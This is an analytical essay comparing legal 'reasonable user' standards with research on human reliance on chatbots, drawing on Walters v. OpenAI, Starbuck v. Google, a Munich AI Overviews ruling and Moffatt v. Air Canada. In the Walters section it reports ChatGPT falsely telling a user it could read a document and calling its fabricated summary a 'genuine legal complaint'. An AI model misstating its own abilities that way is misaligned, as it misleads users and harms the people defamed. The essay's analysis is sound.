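# The Reasonable User in Law and Measured Human Reliance on Chatbots

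## What courts and researchers each mean by relying on a chatbot

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions and requests in ordinary language. Most current chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on large language models, which produce text by predicting one fragment after another. Some of that text is false, and a false statement that a chatbot makes up and presents as fact is called a hallucination. Many people could encounter one. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users, although OpenAI has acknowledged that such counts can include a person more than once if they have several accounts or devices, as Daniel Walker reports in Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. Courts and regulators have begun to ask what a sensible person would make of a chatbot's answer, while psychologists and computer scientists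 measure what people do with one. Both groups use the word "reliance", but they do not always mean the same thing by it.

Suppose a tenant's landlord writes to tell her that her rent will go up in thirty days. She asks a chatbot whether that is enough notice, and it replies in one confident sentence that thirty days is the legal minimum. The law where she lives requires sixty. A line of small grey type under the text box reads, "ChatGPT can make mistakes."

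If the matter came to court, a judge might ask how a reasonable user would have understood that answer, given that line, while a researcher would ask what users actually do when they see such an answer.

### The reasonable user

The reasonable user is a recent variant of the reasonable person, a hypothetical figure of ordinary sense and care against whom courts judge people's conduct. The idea goes back at least to 1837, when an English court heard the case of a man who had built a haystack close to his neighbour's land. People warned him several times over five weeks that the stack was dangerous. He said he would chance it, the hay caught fire, and two of the neighbour's cottages burned down. The judge told the jury to ask whether the man had used the caution of a prudent person in his circumstances. Lawyers call this standard objective because the man's own opinion of the danger did not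 settle whether he had been careful enough.

English judges often describe the reasonable man as a passenger on the Clapham omnibus, a London bus. In *Healthcare at Home Limited v The Common Services Agency*, Lord Reed (2014) listed similar figures, including the "right-thinking member of society" from defamation law, and called all of them legal fictions. A judge or jury can decide what such a person would do without surveying what most people do. If nine drivers in ten speed past a school, a jury may still decide that a reasonable driver would slow down. Similarly, a court could hold that a reasonable tenant looks up the rule before she pays, even if hardly any tenants do. Lawyers dispute how far "reasonable" may differ from "average".

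So the judge's question about the tenant is partly about what people ought to do, and measuring tenants' behaviour can't fully answer it. But judges usually also make assumptions about how people actually behave. For example, a judge might reason that a person who has seen a warning *would* doubt the answer, and researchers can test that kind of assumption.

### Trust and reliance

Researchers separate trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude towards a system, which may or may not lead a person to act on its output. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the output or adopting it as one's own answer. The tenant trusts the chatbot if she thinks its answers on housing law are generally sound, and she relies on it when she pays the higher rent after thirty days.

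*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), which maps the duties of New York lawyers onto research about automation, draws on an older account by Lee and See in which trust is only one influence on whether people rely on a system. Trust combines with other attitudes, such as a person's sense of the risk and confidence in their own ability, to form an intention to rely, which becomes action only if circumstances allow. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds that people also rely on a system to save time, lighten their work or find out what it can do. A student who distrusts chatbots may still paste in an answer when a deadline is minutes away, and a wrong dose could kill, so even a doctor who thinks highly of chatbots may look it up. A survey in which most people say they distrust chatbots is therefore weak evidence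 that they would refuse to act on a chatbot's answer.

Williams observes that the New York documents imposing duties on lawyers do not mention trust, and attributes this to law regulating conduct rather than attitudes. That seems right for those duties, but it fits defamation less well, because the injury there lies in what a reader comes to believe about someone, even if the reader never acts on it.

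### When reliance goes wrong

Ibrahim and colleagues define overreliance as accepting a wrong output or delegating to a system when one should not. The tenant who pays early has overrelied. So has a programmer who accepts chatbot code with a security hole, even if the programmer had the expertise to spot it. Most people who overrely do not intend to shed responsibility. Underreliance means rejecting a correct output. If the law had really required only thirty days, a tenant who dismissed the answer because "these things make everything up" would have underrelied, and perhaps paid a solicitor to hear the same thing. A warning that scared people away from every answer would eliminate overreliance but cause a lot of underreliance.

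A careful user who accepts a convincing false answer can overrely in the researchers' sense without being unreasonable in the courts' sense. An experimenter who plants a false answer counts everyone who accepts it as having overrelied, because the experimenter knows it is false. A court deciding whether someone relied reasonably looks at what that person knew and could have found out at the time.

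A lawyer can also break a court's rule by relying on a chatbot in a way that an experimenter would score as correct. New York's courts adopted a model rule in 2026, which individual judges may choose to use, that requires people who use AI in a court filing to "carefully review" it and make sure it contains no invented cases. Suppose a lawyer files a chatbot's draft unread and every citation happens to be sound. The lawyer has broken the rule, but an experimenter who scored only the citations would record a correct decision to rely. (The part of the definition about improper delegation narrows this gap, but an experimenter needs some separate ground for calling the delegation improper.) Most experimenters score the result, but the American Bar Association looks at the lawyer's reason for relying. In an ethics opinion that Williams analyses, it lets lawyers verify less when earlier testing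 of a tool gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

### Automation bias

Long before chatbots, researchers in aviation and medicine noticed a pattern in how people defer to machines. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. According to an older definition by Mosier and colleagues, which appears in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, people use the automated cue as a shortcut instead of looking for information themselves. The definition also divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds.

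An error of commission is following wrong advice. The tenant commits one if she accepts the chatbot's answer of thirty days when the lease in front of her states sixty. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The tenant makes one if she pastes the lease into the chatbot and asks for anything unusual, it lists only two harmless clauses, and she signs without noticing a third that is unlawful.

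*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with the alert software that doctors use when they prescribe drugs, measured the two kinds separately. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than they did without the software, so having the tool had made them less watchful. Chatbots' fluent, assured prose could well strengthen automation bias, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors' reasoning, treats this only as a plausible concern, and none of the studies it covers had tested it directly.

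### Calibration, verification and belief

Trust calibration is how closely a person's confidence in a system's answers matches how often those answers are right. If nine in ten of a chatbot's answers on housing law are correct, a well-calibrated user expects nine in ten to be correct. Williams stresses that confidence has to match accuracy on each task. A user who has had good recipes from a chatbot has no particular reason to be as confident in its answers on tenancy law.

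A user can be perfectly calibrated and still not know which answers are wrong. Someone who knows that one answer in ten is wrong, but accepts all ten, accepts every error. To do better, the user needs some way to tell good answers from bad.

Verification means checking an answer against something other than the answer itself. A tenant verifies a chatbot's reply when she opens the housing statute, but not when she rereads the reply and finds that it still sounds right. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of experiments relevant to the chatbots that companies, hospitals and public bodies offer, distinguishes attempted from successful verification, since a person can check and still miss the error.

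Belief uptake is a change in what a person believes after reading a chatbot's output. The tenant who moves out before the increase takes effect never acts on the answer, but she may go on believing that thirty days is the law and tell her sister so. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which a chatbot's suggestions shifted both the opinions people expressed while writing with its help and the opinions they held themselves. A person can also rely on an answer without believing it, like the student who hands one in at five to midnight.

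### Five steps between a warning and a safe user

The idea that the warning in grey type protects the tenant assumes that she will notice it, doubt the chatbot's answer, check it, find the error, and decline to rely on it. The law professor Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes a shorter version of this assumption from the 2025 ruling in Walters v. OpenAI. The Georgia court reasoned that a user who knew of ChatGPT's past fabrications and had seen its disclaimers would not have believed a false answer without trying to verify it.

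Blanchard and colleagues distinguish skepticism, verification and reliance, and divide verification by whether it succeeds. Adding notice of the warning as the first step gives the five steps. The researchers also insist that a person can manage one step and fail at the next.

People can notice the warning without doubting the answer. The tenant may have read the line many times and agree with it as a general remark about chatbots, but it contains nothing about thirty days. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spearing and colleagues (2025) in which telling people that AI is an unreliable source lowered their general trust in it, but specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation still influenced their reasoning.

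Even if a user doubts an answer, she may not check it, because checking takes time and she would have to know where to look. In another study that the review covers, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted plausible falsehoods into a chatbot's replies and recorded 77 people using it for quizzes, summaries and travel plans. One habit that distinguished the people who overrelied most was accepting misinformation despite hesitation.

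A user who checks a chatbot's answer may still miss the error. The tenant might find a page about another state, where thirty days is correct, and become more confident in the wrong answer. Even a much better check would miss some errors. Williams points out that a lawyer who looks up every citation in a chatbot's draft will catch the invented cases, but nothing in the draft points to the controlling case that the chatbot left out. To find that case, the lawyer must redo the research.

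A person who finds the discrepancy may still follow the chatbot. The tenant reads "sixty days" in a council leaflet, assumes the leaflet is out of date, and pays. Bengio and colleagues say that one general reason people follow bad automated advice is that they think the machine's judgement is better than their own.

One can write the whole chain as a product. Let $N$, $D$, $C$, $F$ and $R$ stand for noticing, doubting, checking, finding the error and refusing to rely. The share of users whom a false answer meets and who come through safely by this route is

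$$P(N)\cdot P(D\mid N)\cdot P(C\mid N,D)\cdot P(F\mid N,D,C)\cdot P(R\mid N,D,C,F).$$

Each factor is the share who manage a step among those who managed all the earlier ones. If every factor were 0.8, which sounds respectable, the product would be about 0.33, and two users in three would drop out somewhere. (The 0.8 is there to show the arithmetic and is not an estimate of anything.)

The formula does not cover every way a user can avoid being misled by a false answer. She may doubt the answer because it conflicts with something she already knows, without any help from the warning, or reject it on a hunch without checking anything. So the number of people who avoid being misled does not measure the warning's effect. Measuring that effect requires comparing people who saw the warning with similar people who did not.

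The source of each factor also calls for caution. Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly all the experiments they reviewed measured reliance, while few measured doubt or checking directly, so researchers often infer doubt and checking from reliance. Researchers also can't safely multiply a rate of checking from one experiment by a rate of finding errors from another, because the people who check are probably not typical. They may know more about the subject or have more at stake, and either could make them better than other users at finding the error once they look.

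## Defamation rulings on whether a reader would believe a chatbot

Defamation is a legal claim over a false statement that damages someone's reputation. The damage depends on how other people understand the statement. If a newspaper falsely reports that a baker waters down the milk, customers who believe or suspect it may go elsewhere. If a comedian makes the same accusation in an obvious sketch, nobody takes it as fact and the baker has no claim. So judges have to decide how a reader would understand the words. In a chatbot case, they ask whether a sensible reader would take the chatbot's answer as fact.

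American judges usually ask whether a reader could reasonably interpret the words as stating "actual facts" about someone, and they consider the whole context, including any cautionary language. The plaintiff must also prove that the defendant communicated the statement to someone other than the plaintiff, which lawyers call publication, and that the defendant was at fault. If the plaintiff is a private person, proving carelessness can be enough. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

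The tenant who reads the chatbot's disclaimer about mistakes loses her own money if she ignores it, but in defamation the loss falls on somebody else, who may never have opened the chatbot. That person can't avoid the harm by checking its answers and can only hope that every stranger who asks about them will check.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist for the gun news site AmmoLand, was researching a lawsuit against the attorney general of Washington State, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation, had brought the suit. Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint, which set out the foundation's allegations. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Beats the Charge* reports that he got a summary after several tries, but it wrongly described a case about embezzlement from the foundation and named Mark Walters,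 a nationally syndicated radio host, as the culprit. Walters was not a party to the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement.

Walters sued OpenAI. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, she gave three independent reasons: the output had no defamatory meaning, OpenAI was not at fault, and Walters had no damages to recover.

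On meaning, Cason first asked how a hypothetical reader would have understood the summary. She found that "a reasonable reader in Riehl's position", as Goldman quotes her, could not have concluded that it communicated actual facts. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* lists several reasons for her conclusion. ChatGPT had displayed warnings that it could not open the link to the complaint and that the lawsuit came after its "knowledge cutoff date", when its training data ended. OpenAI had warned repeatedly, including in its terms of use, that ChatGPT might produce inaccurate information. Riehl had seen it produce "flat-out fictional responses" before. He also had the real complaint, and within about ninety minutes he had worked out that the summary was untrue.

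Cason also held that the accusation carried no defamatory meaning because Riehl admitted he had not believed it. This finding was subjective, since it depended on what Riehl himself concluded, while her first applied an objective test of what a reasonable reader could have concluded. On her reasoning, either finding was enough to defeat the claim.

Cason's objective finding still depends heavily on Riehl. Courts normally put the reasonable person in the real person's circumstances, as the English jury did with the man and his haystack. But the "position" in which Cason put the reasonable reader included what Riehl had learned from past use, what ChatGPT had told him that day and what was on his desk. The more of a real reader's knowledge a judge attributes to the hypothetical reader, the closer the objective test comes to a test of what the real reader thought.

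Suppose an event organiser thinking of booking Walters asks a chatbot whether there is anything to worry about and gets the same accusation. She has no complaint to compare the answer with, has pasted no link for the chatbot to refuse, and has only used it for travel plans, which turned out fine. Of everything Cason relied on, only OpenAI's general disclaimers would apply to her. Cason did not have to decide whether they would have been enough. Goldman points out that if such disclaimers can defeat a claim by themselves, no lawsuit of this kind can succeed, but he also thinks the case was too weak to show much about when AI companies are liable.

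Riehl is also the only user whose behaviour the court had evidence about, and he completed all five steps: he saw the warnings, doubted the answer, checked it, found the error and declined to rely on it. OpenAI stressed this in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), where one heading reads "Riehl Immediately Verifies That ChatGPT Had Made a Mistake". He does show that a warned user can behave as the court supposed, but every step was unusually easy for him. He sat on the board of the foundation that had brought the lawsuit, and Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* reports that he was a longtime friend of Walters. An accusation that his friend had stolen from the foundation would have struck him as odd even without a disclaimer.

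The other two grounds would have ended the case even if Riehl had believed every word. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would hallucinate. Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error no matter how much care it took, which is strict liability, not negligence. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's place would have done differently. As a public figure, he also had to prove actual malice, but Cason found "no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that this output would probably be false, in a passage quoted by AEI, a Washington think tank. On damages, Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual loss, and he could not recover punitive damages because he never asked for a correction or retraction, the ABA Journal reports.

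In this ruling, the disclaimers helped to show that a reasonable reader would not have believed the output. They also helped to show that OpenAI had been careful, since Cason credited the company with extensive steps to warn users. These two points require different evidence. A warning that everybody ignores might still show that a company tried to be careful, at least until the company learns that everybody ignores it, but it wouldn't show that anybody doubted the answer.

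### The argument that reasonable users could believe ChatGPT

Walters had argued that OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a research tool, and that people who use a research tool expect facts, "not fiction or satire". He wanted a jury to decide. In December 2024 the Technology Law and Policy Clinic at New York University made a fuller version of the argument in an amicus brief, a submission from a non-party that wants to inform the judge. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic* (Musser, Wang and Karr, 2024) supported neither side but asked the court to reject OpenAI's claim that, because of its disclaimers, no reasonable user could believe ChatGPT's output.

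Musser and colleagues began with precedents on cautionary words. In *Harcrow v. Struhar* (1999), the defendant had written that he was not saying the plaintiffs were responsible for an "atrocious act". A Georgia court held that this did not overcome the plain meaning of the accusation. The US Supreme Court had held in 1990 that a writer cannot escape liability for accusing someone of a crime just by adding "I think". They also borrowed an example from the law professor Eugene Volokh, in which a newspaper calls a man a child molester. A front-page warning that the newspaper sometimes prints inaccurate information would not give it immunity.

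The newspaper comparison is good but imperfect. Readers know that newspapers are mostly right, so they learn little from a general warning. A user of ChatGPT in 2023 had more reason to take such a warning seriously. Still, a notice that a product "can make mistakes" differs from one that it writes fiction. Musser and colleagues accept that a label saying "fiction" or "parody" may well defeat a defamation claim. A warning about mistakes implies that the product is meant to state facts and sometimes fails, which makes it an odd basis for holding that no reader would take the answer as factual.

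The clinic next pointed to OpenAI's marketing. The company had promoted its GPT-4 model for "greater accuracy", published the model's scores on standardised tests and released a search engine built on the same technology. Musser and colleagues argued that a company should not be able to advertise accuracy to customers and then tell a court that no reasonable customer would believe the product. This argument has force for ChatGPT users in general but is weaker for Riehl. OpenAI announced the search engine in July 2024, more than a year after his queries, and he had testified about what he believed, so nobody needed to infer it from marketing.

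The clinic and the judge interpreted the conversation differently. ChatGPT first told Riehl that it had no access to the internet and could not read or retrieve documents. Then it replied, "Yes, I can read the document you provided," and later described its own invention as a "genuine legal complaint". Cason counted the refusal as a warning. Musser and colleagues thought that the later assurances undid it. If ChatGPT had left it at the refusal, they wrote, a reasonable user might have treated anything that followed as made up, but ChatGPT then confidently told the user that the problem had gone away.

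Both readings seem possible for a real person. One user would distrust what a chatbot says about a file's contents after it contradicts itself about whether it can open the file. Another would assume that the second attempt had worked, as second attempts with computers often do. The wording doesn't show which reaction is more common, and neither does Riehl's reaction, given how much else he knew.

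Musser and colleagues also drew on psychology, arguing that repeated exposure to chatbots builds an intuitive trust that persists even when users know that some answers are false. They quoted OpenAI's own documentation for GPT-4: "Hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful". A user who has found the last fifty answers correct stops looking for errors. But the brief also collected studies showing how often the models of that time went wrong, including one in which GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its citations and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. Those figures help to show that chatbots can do harm, but they give weaker support to the claim that a *reasonable* user would believe one, since a sensible person ought to doubt a product that invents half its references.

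The clinic asked the court to accept that users could believe ChatGPT. To keep OpenAI and other AI companies from being liable for every false answer, it relied on the fault requirement, under which plaintiffs would have to identify specific and unreasonably risky conduct. Walters would probably still have lost under that approach, since Cason found no evidence of fault. But the event organiser's belief would count, and the parties would argue about what OpenAI had done to prevent the error.

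AEI argues that Cason's ruling gives journalists a reason not to rely on chatbot output. If the output cannot be trusted to state actual facts, a journalist who repeats it is acting negligently and recklessly. This reasoning puts the duty to check on the person who repeats the statement. It does not protect someone whose prospective employer reads the false answer and believes it but never repeats it.

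### Starbuck v. Google

In July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to apply the reasoning in Walters to Google. Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, had sued over 22 statements that Google's AI tools produced about him between August and October 2025, including false claims that he had a criminal record and that several women had accused him of sexual assault. Google does not contend that any of the statements are true. It asked the court to dismiss the case at the outset, but Judge Adams (2026) declined in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*.

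A defendant who moves to dismiss argues that the plaintiff would lose even if everything in the complaint were true. At this stage, the judge must accept the plaintiff's factual allegations and draw reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour. Delaware's standard is particularly low, requiring only that success be possible, not probable.

Google argued that its tools carry warnings about accuracy, so no reasonable person could have relied on their output. Adams left the argument open, saying it came too early. Starbuck's complaint did not mention any disclaimers, and Google had not properly put them in evidence. Google asked the judge to take "judicial notice" of them, which means accepting a fact without proof because it is beyond serious dispute. Adams refused, writing that the court could not determine "what disclaimer was presented to whom". The opinion lists some of the missing facts: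 how prominent the notice was at the time, what it said, and whether and how Google showed it to people researching Starbuck.

This matters for the first of the five steps, because it is harder to prove that a particular reader saw a disclaimer beside a particular answer than to prove that the company has one. The proof gets harder still when a lawsuit covers several products. Starbuck's allegations cover Bard, Google's first chatbot, its successor Gemini, and other tools that run on Gemini. In Walters, the parties had already gathered evidence about what one man had on his screen. Google wanted to rely on the finding from that case without equivalent evidence about what readers saw in Starbuck's.

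Google also relied on Cason's subjective finding and noted that Starbuck had not claimed anyone believed the statements. Adams replied that Delaware law does not require proof of belief. A plaintiff there must show that a third party *would understand* the statement as defamatory, even if the third party did not believe it. Disbelief like Riehl's, which defeated Walters's claim, would therefore not defeat a claim in Delaware, although what a reasonable reader could have believed remains an open question.

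Starbuck described two people who had come to him about the outputs. One asked whether people had accused him of assault. The other told him they believed he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Adams observed that both had sought confirmation, which suggested that they "did not immediately discount" what they had read. Adams therefore treated a request for confirmation as a sign that the reader might believe the output, whereas Cason had treated a reader's inclination to verify as a sign of disbelief.

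Adams's inference seems closer to how people behave. People check claims that they half believe, since they have no need to ask about one they are sure is nonsense, and a reputation can suffer in the meantime. The woman who asked Starbuck about the assault allegations did roughly what a disclaimer recommends, and he still had to deny them to her in person. Checking a defamatory claim therefore does not always prevent the harm, even if the check succeeds.

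It is unclear how many people saw the false statements. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI "admitted" to having given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe this output while maintaining that the same system constantly made things up about him. The objection is fair, and the figure may also be a hallucination. Adams let it stand only because it was *possible* that the system tracked its users and had reported the number correctly. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, explains that it is difficult to work out how many people received a given falsehood because a chatbot can give different users different answers to similar questions.

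Google also argued that the disclaimers ruled out actual malice. Unlike Walters, Starbuck alleges that Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements, and that the company did nothing. He also alleges, again relying on the system's own output, that Google deliberately engineered its AI to defame him. Adams noted that Google had cited no case on how a general disclaimer affects a claim of intentional falsehood. If Starbuck can prove that he had already reported the error, a notice that errors can happen is a poor answer to his claim.

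None of this means that Google is liable, or even that an AI's output can be defamatory, which Google conceded only for the purposes of the motion. The Walters case shows how little a failed motion to dismiss decides. OpenAI also argued there that responsible use of a chatbot includes fact-checking its answers, and in January 2024 Cason denied its motion to dismiss without giving reasons, as MediaPost's *OpenAI Must Face Libel Suit Over Chatbot Fabrication, Judge Rules* reports. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* presumed that she agreed with much of Walters's argument. Sixteen months later, after the evidence had been submitted, she ruled for OpenAI on every ground.

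### The Munich judgment on AI Overviews

A German court has dealt most directly with the claim that users know they should check AI output. On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court I (LG München I, 2026) granted a Munich publishing house and its subsidiary most of the preliminary injunction they sought against Google in case 26 O 869/26. The case concerned AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries Google displays with its search results.

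When someone typed the publisher's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". In January 2026, a search with that word added produced an overview that began, in translation, "Yes", followed by a statement that the company was known for dubious business practices. Below that were a list of the scam's typical features and advice for victims. The system had confused the publishers with other businesses. None of the pages it linked to connected them with those businesses, and the first page it cited did not mention the publishers.

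German courts interpret a disputed statement by its objective meaning, as an unbiased and sensible audience would understand it. They start from the wording and consider any context the audience could see. The court found that the overview was Google's own statement because it organised and evaluated material in its own words and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google therefore could not rely on the rules that protect search engines when they merely point to other people's content.

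According to paragraph 43 of the judgment, Google's lawyers argued that sensible users can see from the links that a summary is based on other people's pages. At the hearing, they added that users can follow the links to check the summary and generally know they need to, because nobody should blindly trust information from an AI. The lawyers made the same assumption about all Google users that the Georgia court made about Riehl.

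The court said it "may be true" that users know this, but did not decide the question. It added that a person who makes a statement is normally still liable for it even if further research could disprove it. German courts had already settled the point for people who read only a newspaper's front page. If a headline makes a complete accusation by itself, the publisher is responsible for it, even if an article inside corrects the impression. Courts have applied the same rule to teasers on websites and apps. The Munich judges reasoned that an AI Overview is likewise complete and understandable on its own. The overview contained no hint that its content might be unreliable, so users ordinarily had no reason to check it.

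They added that AI Overviews would lose much of the usefulness Google had described to the court if everybody accepted that an overview was unreliable and that they had to open every link to check it. The New York clinic had similarly complained that OpenAI was promoting a product for its reliability while asking a court to treat it as unreliable. A Canadian tribunal took a related view of an airline's chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*.

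Google could reply that a summary may be useful even to someone who checks it, such as a researcher deciding which three of ten links to open. That is a real use, but probably not the main one, and it fits badly with an overview that answers a question about a company's honesty by opening with "Yes" and ending with advice.

The Munich judges allowed that users may know they should check AI answers, but also said that users ordinarily have no reason to. The two statements are consistent if the first is about AI in general and the second is about the answer on the screen, as with the tenant who accepts the warning but doesn't doubt "thirty days". Still, the judges had no more evidence about how users behave than Cason had about users other than Riehl. Their second statement is also an assumption, though it supports the opposite conclusion.

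However, the judgment depends less on its assumption than Cason's objective finding does. If researchers showed that most people do check AI Overviews, the rule about front pages would still apply, because it does not excuse a publisher whose careful readers find the correction. The injunction also required no proof of fault and awarded no damages. It forbids Google from repeating the specified claims in such overviews, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The court thought a duty to examine an overview might arise only after someone complains, but the publishers had complained by email and through Google's form.

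The ruling may not last. Google has said it will appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026), and So (2026) reports its public objections in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*. The ruling is also only a preliminary injunction, a provisional order that a court grants faster and on less proof than a full trial would require.

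### How the three courts pictured the reader

| | Walters v. OpenAI | Starbuck v. Google | Munich, 26 O 869/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | ChatGPT in 2023 | Google's AI tools, including Gemini | AI Overviews in Google Search |
| Reader | A reasonable reader in the position of Riehl, who knew that ChatGPT made things up | Unidentified users, and two people who approached Starbuck | An unbiased and sensible audience |
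| Warning in evidence | Disclaimers, plus notices in the chat about the link and the cutoff date | None | An "AI Overview" label, source links and an information box behind a menu |
| Stage | Summary judgment, after the parties had gathered evidence | Motion to dismiss denied | Preliminary injunction; Google said it would appeal |
| Assumption about checking | A reasonable user like Riehl would try to verify before believing | None | Users may know they should check, but a self-contained answer gives them no reason to |

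The Georgia and Munich rulings differ partly because the courts assumed different amounts of reading time. According to Quinn Emanuel, the reasonable reader in Georgia has "time for reflection". The German rule about front pages is meant to protect people from the impression a page makes at a glance. A person who reflects on a chatbot's answer is more likely to remember the disclaimer and to notice that an accusation is implausible. Which of these readers better represents someone searching on a phone is partly a question of fact, and neither court had data on it.

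The plaintiffs also differ in the actual readers they can offer as evidence. Walters had to rely on a man who did not believe the output, and Starbuck has so far described two people without naming them. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has sued Google, alleging that customers cancelled contracts after an AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. If customers testify that they read the answer, believed it and took their business elsewhere, it would be hard to argue that no reasonable person would believe it. Google could still argue that those customers were careless, but a jury might well identify with paying customers of an ordinary business.

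Time may also weaken the assumption in Walters. Tedone argues that it will become harder to sustain as people trust AI more and treat its output as authoritative despite disclaimers. Chatbots have also changed. Two of the red flags Riehl saw were warnings that ChatGPT could not open his link and that its knowledge stopped before the lawsuit began. Both reflected the product's limits in 2023. A chatbot that searches the web can open the link and need not give either warning, and its false answers may appear with real sources listed underneath, as happened in Munich.

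## What consumer, negligence and product liability law expect of a user

Outside defamation, a false answer usually harms the user who relied on it, so the company can argue that the user should have checked it. How much this argument matters depends on the branch of law. A disclaimer that defeats one claim can be nearly irrelevant to another on the same facts.

### A customer who did not follow the link

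In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline's chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could still claim its reduced bereavement fare if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to a page that said the airline did not accept requests after travel. Moffatt paid full price, applied for a partial refund and did not get it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages.

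Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which means causing someone a loss through a careless false statement. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been careless, that Moffatt "reasonably relied" on the statement, and that a loss followed. The reliance requirement sets a standard for the user's conduct, because the claim fails if a sensible customer would have looked further.

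Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its site. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline had not explained why the bereavement page was "inherently more trustworthy than its chatbot", or why customers should have to double-check one part of its website against another. He found Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot reasonable. An experimenter would have scored it as overreliance, because Moffatt accepted a wrong answer when the right one was a click away.

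Rivers's reasoning works because both statements came from the same company and concerned its own rules. A customer who finds that two pages of one website disagree has no obvious reason to prefer either, and nobody outside Air Canada knows its refund policy better than the airline does. The tenant, however, has a good reason to trust the housing statute over a chatbot, and OpenAI did not write the statute. So the ruling supports someone who relied on a bank's or council's chatbot to explain that organisation's own procedures, but it gives much weaker support to someone who relied on ChatGPT for the law.

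The decision also leaves open what a disclaimer would have achieved, because the case didn't involve one. Air Canada relied on terms in its tariff but never produced them. If a line beside the chat window had read "Check our fares page before you book", the airline would at least have had an answer to Rivers's question about which page to trust.

English judges have reached different results on disclaimers of this kind. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), the House of Lords, then the highest British court, accepted that a careless statement could make its author liable for financial loss. The bank still won, because it had given its reference "without responsibility". In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), a woman bought a modest house relying on a valuation made for her mortgage lender. She had signed a form disclaiming responsibility for the valuation and had not paid for her own survey. A chimney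 later collapsed. The Lords held the surveyor liable because the disclaimer failed a statutory test of reasonableness. Buyers of modest houses commonly relied on such valuations, and a second survey was expensive. Checking a chatbot's answer is often cheaper than surveying a house, so a chatbot company would have a better argument than the surveyor did, at least where the user could look the answer up.

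*Moffatt* is well known, but it is a weak precedent. In a mailing-list post titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and the airline never explained its main argument. A better-prepared company might have persuaded the tribunal that a customer who sees a link to the policy should click on it.

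### The American consumer who skips the fine print

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices. Under its test, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer "acting reasonably in the circumstances" about something material, meaning something likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC set out this test in a policy statement that it still uses (FTC, 1983) and restated it in another (FTC, 2016).

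A company does not answer for every misunderstanding. The FTC's example is the few people who believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a consumer's interpretation can be reasonable even if most consumers do not share it, and misleading "a significant minority of reasonable consumers" is enough. Suppose a company advertises its chatbot as accurate and prints a disclaimer below. If seven customers in ten discount the boast because of the disclaimer and three take it at face value, the company may still have deceived people, provided that the three were reasonable. (The FTC gives no percentage for a significant minority.)

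The FTC also takes into account the audience an advertisement targets. For advertising aimed at the terminally ill, it considers how an ordinary member of that group would react, since they may be especially susceptible to exaggerated promises of a cure. It would judge an advertisement to doctors by what doctors know. Under this approach, a company that promotes a health chatbot to worried patients could not defend itself by describing how a sceptical software engineer would read the same page.

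The FTC's policy statement recognises that in many circumstances "reasonable consumers do not read the entirety of an ad". They may glance only at a headline, so accurate text below it may not help. The Munich judges reasoned similarly about AI Overviews. In a case against the supermarket chain Giant Food, an FTC examiner found that "very few if any" readers would read the fine print. In another case, the makers of Listerine mouthwash had included a formal statement that it did not absolutely prevent colds, then promised fewer colds. The FTC held that the formal statement did not correct the false message. The position looks rather similar when a chatbot carries a disclaimer that it can make mistakes, then answers confidently and assures the user that the answer is genuine.

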